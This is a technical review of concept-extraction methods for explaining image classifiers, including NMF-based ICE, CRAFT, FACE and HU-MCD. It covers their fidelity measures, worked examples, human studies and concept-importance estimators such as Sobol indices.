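Factorization suits medical images because training a segmentation model otherwise requires pathologists to outline tissue by hand. In *Segmentation by Factorization*, Gildenblat and Hadar (2024) built general dictionaries by clustering the activations of several networks on a large collection of tissue images. They reused these dictionaries to factorize new images into masks. The masks were much better when the activations came from networks trained on pathology images.

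Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*, used a method closer to DFF. They studied a prostate cancer classifier built on VGG-16, which is slightly shallower than VGG-19. Whole slides are too large for one pass through the network, so the researchers cut each slide into overlapping tiles of 512 × 512 pixels, and each tile gives a 32 × 32 grid of activations. They fitted NMF to 37,332 tiles from 24 slides, then kept the dictionary fixed and coded all 87 slides with it. They left out the positions at each tile's border and averaged the remaining activations where tiles overlapped.

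With k = 6, a pathologist could describe every concept. One picked out small round holes in the tissue and was highly sensitive to the tiny gland openings typical of the cancer. Another marked tissue edges. A third marked chains of densely packed nuclei, which were cancerous in slides with a tumour but included normal tissue in slides without one, so labelling the concept "cancer" would have been a mistake. Two pairs of concepts also overlapped, so the six vectors did not each correspond to a separate kind of tissue.

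Bajger and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict the classifier's decision for each of 10,000 tiles from the total amount of each of the six concepts in the tile. The regression agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time. About 84% of the tiles were negative, so always answering "no cancer" would have agreed roughly 84% of the time. The concepts for densely packed nuclei and small holes raised the predicted probability of cancer, while tissue edges lowered it. This shows that the six concepts retain most of the information behind the decision, but a regression cannot establish which of them the classifier uses.

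Bajger and colleagues also compared the concepts with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to map the regions behind a prediction. In tiles classified as cancer, the map for one concept had a correlation of 0.85 with the Grad-CAM map, but the regions where both were positive had an average intersection over union of only 0.27. They interpret the low overlap as a sign that NMF gives more nuanced information. It could also result from counting every position with a value above zero, which gives faint responses the same weight as strong ones.

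Researchers can skip the factorization when they have labels. *Benchmarking Computational Pathology Foundation Models For Semantic Segmentation* (2026) cites activation factorization as earlier work, but compares ten pathology networks by training a supervised classifier on their attention maps. These maps show how strongly each patch influences the network's summary of the image.

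## Running the network on reconstructed activations

Bajger and colleagues' regression showed that the codes contain most of the information behind a classifier's decisions, but it did not show that the classifier would make the same decisions from the codes alone. Invertible concept-based explanations (ICE), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2021, allow a direct test. The analyst replaces the activations partway through the network with their reconstruction, and the remaining layers classify the result.

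### The procedure

The analyst splits the network f at one layer into two parts, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). The part g turns a photograph x into activations, and h turns activations into class scores. The rest takes four steps:

1. Run g on training photographs, stack the grid positions as the rows of A, and fit U and V.
2. Run g on a new photograph and compute the code of each position, keeping V fixed.
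3. Multiply the codes by Vᵀ and return the rows to their grid positions.
4. Run h on the rebuilt block and compare its class scores with the original ones.

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the block has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. With k = 10, the second step reduces it to 490 numbers, and h receives only the block reconstructed from those numbers and the dictionary.

The word "invertible" is therefore slightly misleading. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, coding a reconstruction returns the same codes. But coding an activation usually loses information, because many different activations share one code. The residual, E = A − UVᵀ, is the difference between the original activations and their reconstruction, and no step of the procedure recovers it from the codes.

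At the last layer before pooling, the effect of the residual on a class score has an exact formula. Let ū be the mean code over the photograph's positions and ē the mean residual, both written as columns. Then

score of class c = b_c + w_c · (Vū) + w_c · ē

Running the network on the reconstructed activations gives the first two terms, so the third is exactly what the explanation leaves out. The third term is zero if the mean residual is perpendicular to the class weights, even if the residual is large. At earlier layers h is not linear, so the analyst has to run it to find how much is lost.

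ACE, the k-means method, doesn't allow this check. It discards some image segments and returns a set of example segments, with no rule for turning them back into a complete block of activations. The analyst therefore can't run h on a reconstruction or measure what the discarded segments contributed. ICE also loses information, but the analyst can measure how much the loss matters.

### Two measures of fidelity

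Fidelity here means agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right. The ICE experiments first appeared in an earlier draft, *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Miller and colleagues, 2020), which measures fidelity in two ways. Writing f̂ for the network on reconstructed activations, they are

label fidelity = (photographs for which f̂ and f predict the same class) / (all photographs)

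score error = (sum of |f_c(x) − f̂_c(x)|) / (sum of f_c(x))

where the sums run over the photographs x, and c is their true class. High label fidelity is good, and so is a low score error.

Label fidelity does not measure changes too small to alter the prediction. The score error measures every change in the true class's score, but it leaves out the other classes, so it can miss that one of them has overtaken the true class. The score error also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every class score would leave all predictions and probabilities the same, but a drop from 10 to 9 would become a drop from 20 to 19, reducing the error from 10% to 5%. The score error is fine for comparing methods on one network, but less suitable for comparing networks.

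### PCA, NMF and clustering compared

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted a separate dictionary for each class, with k between 5 and 50, and evaluated the results on held-out photographs. For the clustering baseline, they took only the k-means step from ACE and applied it to the same activations as the other methods, so the baseline doesn't test ACE as a whole. K-means can then be inverted by replacing the activation at each position with its cluster centre.

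PCA had the highest fidelity by both measures, NMF was close behind, and clustering was clearly the worst. All three improved as the number of concepts k grew, but the gap between PCA and NMF widened. Using the approximation itself as the classifier reduced accuracy by 2% to 5% with 30 or more concepts.

Clustering does poorly because it allows only k different activations at any position. To explain why NMF does worse than PCA, Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF can't use negative numbers or add a constant. PCA stores the mean activation separately, which amounts to one extra vector not counted in k. That vector should matter most when k is small, so it can't explain why the gap widens as k grows. The gap could widen because of non-negativity, or because the NMF algorithm stops at poor local minima more often when it has more vectors to fit.

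Preserving the label was an easier test than the 1,000 classes suggest. Only the top five classes were candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time rather than 0.1%, and a reconstruction that raised a sixth class above all five would not have counted as a failure. The separate dictionaries probably helped too. If a dictionary was fitted only to photographs of huskies, the remaining layers will tend to classify anything reconstructed from it as a husky. Even the average husky activation, used in place of every reconstruction, might preserve the label of most huskies that the network classifies correctly. A husky that the network misclassifies as a wolf would be a better test, because the reconstruction would have to preserve the wrong label.

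### Decision trees on ICE's concepts

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, tested a version of ICE in which several classes share a dictionary. Their method, TreeICE, replaces the last part of the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about how much of each concept is in the photograph. They trained the tree to reproduce the network's predictions on the bird photographs and compared it with ordinary ICE, which uses the network's own final weights.

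They varied the number of concepts from 5 to 30 and the number of bird species from 4 to 14. On average, ICE agreed with the network on 88.9% of photographs, and the tree agreed with it on 78.7%. But with only five concepts, ICE's agreement fell to 20% or less as the number of species grew, while the tree's stayed above 50%. Agreement levelled off for both methods at around 15 concepts.

The results with five concepts are probably the most informative. The tree's success means that the codes still contained information about the species. The network's final weights could not use that information because they were trained on the original activations, while the tree was trained on the codes. The accuracy of a second model trained on the codes can therefore overstate how well the network performs on reconstructed activations.

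Mutahar and Miller mainly wanted to know whether people could follow the explanations. They showed 70 people either trees or linear explanations, then asked them to predict which of four species the network would choose for each of six photographs. People who saw trees were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those who saw linear explanations (p = 0.02), although the trees described the network less accurately.

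### A small error that changes the label

It is tempting to assume that a good reconstruction guarantees the same prediction. A layer with two units is enough to show that it doesn't. Suppose unit 1 responds to fur and unit 2 responds weakly to blue eyes. A photograph of a wolf gives (10, 0) and one of a husky gives (10, 1). The classifier's scores are

wolf = 1 × unit 1

husky = 24 × unit 2

With k = 1, the best NMF vector is about (1, 0.05), which is nearly pure fur. The reconstruction error is only 5%, but it has averaged the eyes:

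| Photograph | Activations | Reconstruction | Wolf score | Husky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | (10, 0) | (9.98, 0.50) | 10 → 9.98 | 0 → 12.0 |
| husky | (10, 1) | (10.03, 0.50) | 10 → 10.03 | 24 → 12.1 |

The classifier now labels both photographs as huskies, so label fidelity is 50%. NMF kept the direction with the largest activations and lost the difference between the photographs, which the classifier depends on. The two fidelity measures also rank the damage to the photographs differently. The wolf photograph loses its label although its wolf score falls by only 0.25%, while the husky photograph keeps its label although its husky score halves.

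PCA gets this example exactly right with one component. After it subtracts the mean, (10, 0.5), the activations differ only in unit 2, so its one concept vector represents the eyes. NMF needs k = 2 to do as well. But PCA would fail in the same way if the photographs also differed strongly in something irrelevant, such as the amount of snow, because the first component would then represent the snow.

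### Adding the classifier to the factorization

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, proposed to correct this by fitting the dictionary to the network's predictions as well as its activations. Their objective is

minimize ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q) over non-negative U and V

Here p and q are the lists of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations and from the reconstruction, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_c log(p_c / q_c) over all classes, is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence is about 2.15 for the wolf in the example. λ sets how much the predictions count relative to the activations.

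Lee and Seung's multiplicative rules don't apply to the new term, because it depends on the classifier. Bhusal and colleagues instead start from an SVD, adjust U and V by gradient descent, and set any negative entries to zero after each step. The classifier stays fixed. Fitting a class with 1,500 photographs took about half a minute on one graphics card.

The penalty can change which directions the dictionary covers, but it can't increase their number. In the example with k = 1, both reconstructions are multiples of the same vector, so the wolf and husky scores always have the same ratio, and no value of λ could preserve both labels.

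### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical support for FACE is Pinsker's inequality:

|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + … ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

A small divergence therefore forces the probabilities to be close. This holds for any reconstruction, including one from plain NMF, so the inequality is an advantage of FACE only if FACE achieves a small divergence. Bhusal and colleagues say that they don't fix the bound in advance. In one test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the mean divergence was 0.302, which limits the sum of differences to 0.777. The measured sum was 0.532, which is within the bound but not small, since it means that about 27% of the probability had moved to different classes.

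They also claim that a low reconstruction error gives no control over predictions, which is too strong. With a linear classifier, no class score can change by more than the length of the residual times the length of the class's weight vector. In the example, the limit for the husky score is 0.5 × 24 = 12, and the wolf photograph's husky score changes by almost exactly that much. The bound may be too loose to be useful, but it exists for a given network, and a perfect reconstruction always preserves the predictions.

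### How well FACE works

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on photographs that the networks had classified correctly: 10,000 from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (everyday scenes) and 4,000 from four classes of CelebA (celebrity faces). They used k = 25 throughout. The table gives ResNet-34's mean squared error per entry of A, followed by its KL divergence; lower is better for both.

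| Data | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.497 / 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.462 / 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.148 / 0.212 | 0.498 / 0.110 | 0.375 / 0.021 |

ICE reconstructed the activations best on all three datasets but didn't preserve the probabilities best on any of them, as the wolf and husky example would suggest. The squared errors may not be strictly comparable, though, since ICE normally uses one row per position while CRAFT and FACE use crops. FACE had the lowest divergence on every dataset, including with a second network, MobileNetV2. Its lead over CRAFT was small on ImageNet with ResNet-34 and large on CelebA. For some classes, the predicted label also changed. CRAFT's reconstructions kept only 40% of the labels for COCO's "train" class, while FACE's kept all of them in every class tested.

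Two further tests examine individual concepts. In the deletion test, Bhusal and colleagues set the codes of the most important concepts to zero one by one and averaged the resulting loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. The insertion test adds concepts back to an empty code and measures how quickly accuracy recovers. FACE scored 0.969, CRAFT 0.932 and ICE 0.908. These differences are substantial, but the researchers chose λ partly using these two scores, which gives FACE some advantage.

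It is much less clear that the new term in the objective caused the improvement. For ImageNet and COCO, Bhusal and colleagues set the term's weight, λ, to 0.00001. At a divergence of 0.3, the penalty then adds only 0.000003 to the objective, while the algorithm stops as soon as a step changes the total by less than 0.001. When they varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every setting from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, which suggests that the penalty had no effect in that range. At higher settings the divergence rose, reaching 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000. A heavier penalty could not increase the divergence if the algorithm found the true minimum each time, so the optimization must have been failing.

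The starting point had a much larger effect. For the class "golf", starting from an SVD instead of random numbers cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. Replacing the KL term with the squared difference in class scores raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the form of the penalty matters. This is hard to reconcile with the flat results for small λ, and it is unclear why the same network and number of concepts gave 0.220 in one test and 0.302 in another. The best evidence for the penalty is probably the CelebA result, where λ was 100,000 and the divergence was a fifth of CRAFT's.

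It is also unclear what the concepts mean once the classifier has helped to shape them. For the CelebA class "gray hair", the top concept was hair with CRAFT and facial features with FACE, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. They may be right, but a dictionary can preserve predictions without dividing the activations into the parts that the network uses. They did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and they list this as a limitation, along with the restriction to convolutional networks.

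### Networks that use only the reconstruction

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the residual by placing a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passing only its reconstruction to the later layers. The class scores then depend only on the codes. This resembles using ICE's approximation as the classifier, except that all classes share the same concepts.

The layers are B-cos layers with no added constants. Each unit's weights are scaled by how well they line up with the input, so for any one photograph the layers together act as a single matrix. A class score is therefore an exact sum of contributions, one from each concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet remains competitive.

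However, the explanation applies to the new network, so someone who needs to understand an existing classifier still has to deal with its residual. The single matrix also changes with the photograph. The contributions add up to the score for that photograph, but they may not predict what the score would be without one of the concepts.

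## CRAFT, which adds image crops, sub-concepts and concept maps

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), by Fel and colleagues, explains an existing classifier, whereas FaCT builds a different one to remove the residual. Like ICE, CRAFT splits the network into g and h and uses NMF, but it builds the activation matrix from image crops. It also adds ways to split an unclear concept into sub-concepts and to map a concept onto the pixels of a photograph.

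The CRAFT paper's main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed which regions mattered, but not what the network had detected in them. The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation were dirt and ski trousers. Photographs of shovels often show dirt or people in ski trousers clearing snow, so the network seems to have mistaken the spacesuit for winter clothing.

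### From crops to codes

The analyst begins with photographs that the network assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly. FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, uses only correctly classified photographs, so it would exclude the astronaut photograph. In their software instructions, Fel and colleagues recommend at least 500 photographs per class.

CRAFT then takes several square crops from each photograph. The CRAFT paper describes these crops as random, but *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which follows CRAFT's strategy, takes them on a regular grid, with neighbouring crops starting about 80% of a crop's width apart. At that spacing, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 crops of 64 × 64 pixels, the default size in Fel and colleagues' library, and 500 photographs give 8,000.

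Each crop is enlarged to full size, and its pooled activations become one row of A. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, A therefore has 8,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Fel and colleagues used k = 25. The crops replace ACE's irregular segments, which must be padded with a plain colour to fill the network's rectangular input. The network may respond to that colour too.

CRAFT ranks the concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much the class score varies when the codes vary at random. For the class "chain saw", the most relevant concepts were the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, of which only the engine and the blade are parts of the saw. The analyst then uses non-negative least squares to compute codes for whole new photographs.

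### Factorizing an unclear concept again

Sometimes the top crops for a concept have nothing obvious in common. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the way concepts within a class merge as the network approaches its final layer, where the classes have to be linearly separable.

Suppose an earlier layer responds to a parachute's canopy with (2, 0) and to its harness with (0, 2). A later unit adds the two numbers, because either one is evidence for "parachute", and outputs 2 for both. If nothing else in the later layer distinguishes canopy from harness, the two crops have identical rows in A and get identical codes. Raising k at the later layer cannot separate them, but applying NMF to the earlier layer does.

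To refine concept j, the analyst selects the crops whose code for it is above the 90th percentile, which would be 800 of the 8,000 crops. She runs these through the network up to an earlier layer, pools the activations and fits a new NMF, whose dictionary columns are the sub-concepts. The sub-concepts are in a different activation space from the parent concept, so they need not add up to it.

Fel and colleagues point out that the usual procedure already divides a larger group into smaller ones. The network's output groups photographs into a class, and factorizing an earlier layer divides the class into concepts. Recursion repeats this step on a concept, dividing it into sub-concepts.

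The 10% rule can miss part of a concept. If 40% of the crops contain the concept, only the quarter of those crops that activate it most strongly go into the second factorization, and a variant that activates the parent concept weakly may not appear. The analyst also decides which concepts are unclear enough to divide, so the hierarchy depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

### Finding a concept in the photograph

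ICE can draw a heat map directly from its codes because each row of A belongs to one grid position. Pooling discards the positions, so CRAFT has to recover them. It measures how much the code u of a concept would change if each pixel x changed slightly:

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a · ∂a/∂x

The factor ∂a/∂x comes from ordinary backpropagation through g. The factor ∂u/∂a is harder to obtain, because u is the solution of an optimization problem and has no single formula that holds for every input.

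One shortcut is the pseudo-inverse of the dictionary. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, it gives u = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀa, with a and u written as columns, and the derivative is the matrix (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This is the least-squares code without the requirement that codes be non-negative. For the earlier activations (3, 1, 0), coded with "dog" (2, 1, 0) and "lawn" (0, 1, 2), the two methods also differ in how fast the codes change with each unit:

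| Method | Code (dog, lawn) | Change in "dog" per unit of activation | Change in "lawn" per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | (1.417, −0.083) | 0.417, 0.167, −0.083 | −0.083, 0.167, 0.417 |
| Non-negative least squares | (1.4, 0) | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The pseudo-inverse would therefore produce a map for "lawn" although the non-negative code contains no lawn.

Fel and colleagues rightly reject the pseudo-inverse for ignoring non-negativity, but their argument confuses two decompositions. They say that the pseudo-inverse comes from an SVD and that the SVD also solves the unconstrained factorization problem, but the pseudo-inverse uses the SVD of V, while the best unconstrained factorization comes from the SVD of A. The simpler reason to reject the pseudo-inverse is that least squares gives a different answer without a sign constraint than with one.

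CRAFT instead starts from the conditions that the correct code must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Let m_j be the slope of ½‖a − uVᵀ‖² as u_j increases. At the solution, every concept satisfies

u_j ≥ 0, m_j ≥ 0 and u_j m_j = 0

If a concept is present, changing its code slightly in either direction must not reduce the error, so the error's slope is zero. If it is absent, adding it must not reduce the error, so the slope is zero or positive. In the example, "dog" has a code of 1.4 and a slope of 0, and "lawn" has a code of 0 and a slope of 0.4.

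The implicit function theorem turns these conditions into derivatives. After a tiny change in the activations, the new code must satisfy the same conditions. The slope for "lawn" is well above zero and stays positive, so its code stays at zero. The slope for "dog" has to remain zero, which requires

5 × (change in "dog") = 2 × (change in unit 1) + 1 × (change in unit 2)

Dividing by 5 gives the 0.4 and 0.2 in the table. For any number of concepts, the analyst writes the equations as F(u, m, a) = 0 and solves

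∂(u, m)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, m))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

The derivative of u is the pseudo-inverse of a smaller dictionary containing only the concepts present in the photograph. This derivative does not exist when a concept's code and slope are both zero, because a small change in one direction, but not the other, would then add the concept.

This method needs only the solution and the slopes m, so the analyst does not have to backpropagate through every iteration of the solver. Scikit-learn does not return m, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver and started it from scikit-learn's answer to save time. They also extended the derivative to the full NMF problem, in which V changes too.

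Given ∂u/∂x, any gradient-based attribution method can explain a concept the same way it explains a class score. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the "chain saw" maps. Methods that hide parts of the photograph and recompute the code don't need the derivative. An even simpler option at the last convolutional layer is to code each of the 49 positions separately with CRAFT's dictionary.

The display can mislead viewers about an object's size. By default, Fel and colleagues' library shows a concept only where its map exceeds the 90th percentile, so the coloured area is about a tenth of the photograph whether the object is small or large.

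### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

A short calculation tests Fel and colleagues' objection that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Let Π be a matrix that puts the rows of A in a different order. Then

‖ΠA − (ΠU)Vᵀ‖ = ‖A − UVᵀ‖

A dictionary therefore fits A equally well after its rows are reordered, as long as the codes are reordered the same way. Swapping every row from the top of the photographs with one from the bottom would not change the set of best dictionaries.

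Position can therefore affect the concepts only through the 2,048 numbers in each row, which contain very little direct information about it. As Zhang and colleagues note, the weights are the same at every position, so the rows differ because they are computed from different regions of the photograph. If the same patch of grass, with the same surroundings, appeared at the top and bottom of the photograph, its activations would be nearly identical in both places. The main exception is near the edges, where the network pads the image with artificial values.

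In real photographs, grass at the top of the image is often farther away, so its texture looks finer, and it may border on sky instead of a dog's legs. NMF can then find two vectors for grass, one for each appearance. CRAFT could do the same, since a crop of distant grass also has a finer texture. Cropping only prevents what lies outside the crop from contributing. This is an advantage over ICE, but a much smaller one than the criticism implies, and Fel and colleagues provide no experiment to support the criticism.

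### Can people predict the classifier?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people anticipate a classifier's decisions. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs together with the classifier's predictions and an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new photographs without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit.

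The test used three classifiers. The first distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias that participants had to discover. The second classified leaves by features that are hard for an untrained person to see. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and participants had to understand its complicated mistakes. In the table, saliency is a heat map made from the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel.

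| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, compared with 62% of the time without them. The concept maps account for a good part of this benefit. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over a plain saliency map was only 0.02, which is too small to mean much. On foxes, CRAFT's users were right 52% of the time, close to chance for two possible answers, while people without explanations reached 60%. Concepts that look informative may have distracted users from a better strategy.

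The comparison with ACE is probably the most reliable, because CRAFT scored higher in all three tests even without its maps. Each ACE and CRAFT group had between 22 and 32 participants. The paper reports participant numbers only for these groups, which suggests that the heat map scores come from the earlier study that introduced the benchmark. If so, differences between the two studies' participants could explain some of CRAFT's advantage over Grad-CAM.

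### Are the sub-concepts clearer?

In another study, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people looked at sets of five crops from one class. Four crops belonged to the same concept, and participants had to find the fifth, the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts found 70.2% of the intruders for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts (p = 0.18). Lay people found 61.1% and 67.0% (p = 0.043).

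Only the lay people's improvement is statistically significant, but the experts' improvement is similar in size, so the p-values are poor evidence that experts benefit less. Most likely, both groups benefit a little.

The participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which group it fit better. The experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and the lay people 75.0%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This shows that the sub-concepts are more visually uniform than their parents. But dividing a mixed group by colour would probably also produce more uniform groups, so the preference does not show that the network uses these divisions. Neither experiment compared the sub-concepts with a second factorization at the original layer, so it is unclear whether going back to an earlier layer caused the improvement.

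### Limits and a test with random weights

Fel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that some concepts are hard to label and that people may see what they expect in the crops. They know of no mathematical measure of how understandable a concept is, so comparing methods requires slow experiments with people. CRAFT also needs enough photographs of each class, so it can't be used in some applications where data are scarce.

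CRAFT also notes that NMF may not have a unique solution, but cites the low variation between runs as reassurance. This variation is in the class-score curves from deletion and insertion tests. Two runs could produce similar curves with different concept vectors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the concepts are stable.

As a check, the CRAFT paper applies the method to a ResNet-50 with random weights. The top concepts for "chain saw" differed drastically from those of the trained network and grouped the crops mainly by colour. CRAFT's concepts therefore depend on what the network has learned, as they should. But even an untrained network can produce groups with something visible in common, so a coherent set of crops is not enough to show that a network has learned a concept.

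*Cluster Paths* (2025) applied CRAFT to a hair-colour classifier and found that the top concepts reflected yellow walls and dark backgrounds. The classifier sometimes mistook brown hair for blond in warm-coloured photographs, so the colour concepts probably point to a real bias here. Without evidence from such errors, it would be hard to tell whether the network relied on the colours or merely preserved them in its activations.

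### Square crops and segmented objects

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that CRAFT still has to rescale its crops. It enlarges a 64-pixel crop to 3.5 times its width and height, so blades of grass appear at a size the network may rarely have processed in a whole photograph. The crop also covers only 8% of the original image, so a church that fills the frame never appears whole, and CRAFT cannot find a concept for its outline.

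An alternative, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts in photographs. It keeps SAM's finest division of the image and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of it. To avoid filling the rest of the image with a colour, HU-MCD passes the photograph and the segment's mask through the classifier together. At each layer after the first, it discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. It leaves the first layer unmasked because strict masking there could erase the shape of a small object, such as a tyre. As a result, the classifier also processes a narrow band around each segment.

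HU-MCD then groups the segments' activations into clusters and fits a few principal components to each. A concept is thus a small subspace instead of a single direction, which could represent something like the ring of curve detectors in InceptionV1. One further subspace holds whatever the concepts leave out. At the penultimate layer, the activation splits into a part for each concept, a_1 to a_m, and a remainder a_0, so the class score (apart from its constant) is

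w_c · a = w_c · a_1 + w_c · a_2 + … + w_c · a_m + w_c · a_0

Grobrügge and colleagues call this a completeness relation and criticize CRAFT for lacking one. CRAFT doesn't report such a sum, but an analyst can calculate it at this layer for any factorization by including the residual, as ICE does. The relation for their own method, HU-MCD, also holds only where the rest of the network is linear.

A study of HU-MCD had 41 participants and covered ten ImageNet classes. Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and matched it to one of five groups of examples. The study also included MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on, which uses grid positions instead of segments.

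| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants found recognizable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |

Participants could recognize many of MCD's concepts but could not tell them apart. HU-MCD also did better when Grobrügge and colleagues covered the concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. When they instead uncovered the concepts one by one, HU-MCD did better than MCD or about as well.

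These results favour segments over ACE's filled patches and over grid positions. The study did not include CRAFT, so it did not test square crops directly. SAM gives HU-MCD an advantage with human judges because it learned from outlines that people had checked or drawn, but the classifier may not divide photographs in the same way. *ConceptScope* (2025) notes that HU-MCD tends to find coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" and has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. The paper proposes a competing method based on sparse autoencoders, but its criticism is plausible, because an outline around an aeroplane can't separate its colour from its shape.

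Bianchi, Campi and colleagues instead use the classifier's activations to choose where to crop. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026), they argue that random crops, and segments chosen without regard to the activations, produce many noisy concepts. Their method groups similar channels, finds the regions where these are highly active and cuts rectangular patches around them. They report more understandable and coherent concepts than earlier methods, with comparable fidelity. Their fidelity test compared the method with CRAFT, using 500 images for each of ten classes. If fidelity is about the same, better crops may mainly make the explanations easier to understand.

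## Measuring how much a concept matters to a decision

A factorization of activations from photographs of St Bernards on lawns will probably return a vector for grass, because many rows of activations come from grass. Removing that vector would raise the reconstruction error, but the network may not need grass to recognise a St Bernard. Fel and colleagues use this example in *A Holistic Approach* to separate finding concepts from measuring their importance. An analyst who doesn't measure importance may assume that the network relies on whichever concepts make sense to a person.

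Fel and colleagues adapt attribution methods, which measure how a class score responds to changes in the pixels. They change the codes instead. With the dictionary V fixed, an image's code u gives a reconstructed activation, and the rest of the network, h, turns this into the score y of one class:

y = h(uVᵀ)

The importance of concept i is then some measure of how y responds to u_i. Almost any attribution method for pixels can be adapted to concepts, and Fel and colleagues derived seven that earlier concept methods had not used.

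### Slopes and contributions

The simplest measure is the directional derivative, ∂y/∂u_i, or how fast the score rises as more of the concept vector is added. Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses it, and ACE and ICE adopted it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares TCAV to saliency, a heat map of the gradient at each pixel.

For ICE, Zhang and colleagues move each activation a a small distance ε along the concept vector in both directions and average the result over all positions and images:

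slope_i = average of [h(a + εv_i) − h(a − εv_i)] / 2ε

At most layers h is not linear, so the slope varies between images and the average only summarizes it. But after the layer ICE uses, only average pooling and a linear map remain, so the slope is exactly w · v_i in every image, where w is the vector of class weights.

A slope takes no account of how much of the concept an image contains. It also grows with the length of v_i, which is arbitrary, so unless the analyst first scales all concept vectors to the same length, a ranking by slope is partly a ranking by scale. Multiplying the slope by the code solves both problems and gives the estimator called gradient times input:

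φ_i = u_i · ∂y/∂u_i

Integrated gradients uses the average slope along a straight path from a code of all zeros to u:

φ_i = u_i · ∫₀¹ ∂h(αuVᵀ)/∂u_i dα

Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points. Occlusion needs no gradient because it sets u_i to zero and measures how far the score falls. RISE multiplies the codes by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the score over the cases where concept i keeps its full amount.

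If h is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give u_i(w · v_i), the concept's contribution to the score. RISE gives half of that plus a constant that is the same for every concept. (The appendix to *A Holistic Approach* also halves the value for integrated gradients, but this is a slip, and it doesn't affect the ranking.)

When h is nonlinear, the estimators can give different results. Suppose the score is u_1u_2, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, and both codes are 1. Gradient times input and occlusion each assign 1 to both concepts, for a total of 2, although the score is 1. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each concept.

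### Sobol indices

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object that neural network gradients are noisy, and that TCAV scores become noisier the farther the layer is from the output. They instead propose total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output varies with its inputs. Bhusal and colleagues later adopted these indices for FACE.

The method multiplies the codes by a mask M of k independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and records the resulting score Y. The index for concept i is

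S_i = E[ Var(Y | all masks except M_i) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains when every mask except M_i is fixed, averaged over the possible values of the fixed masks. A concept has an index of zero if varying its mask does not change the network's output. CRAFT estimates the index from a quasi-random sequence of masks, which covers the possible values more evenly than ordinary random numbers.

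The total index includes interactions between concepts. For the score u_1u_2, Var(Y) is 7/144 and the numerator is 4/144 for each concept, so both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the 1/7 of the variance that comes from their interaction.

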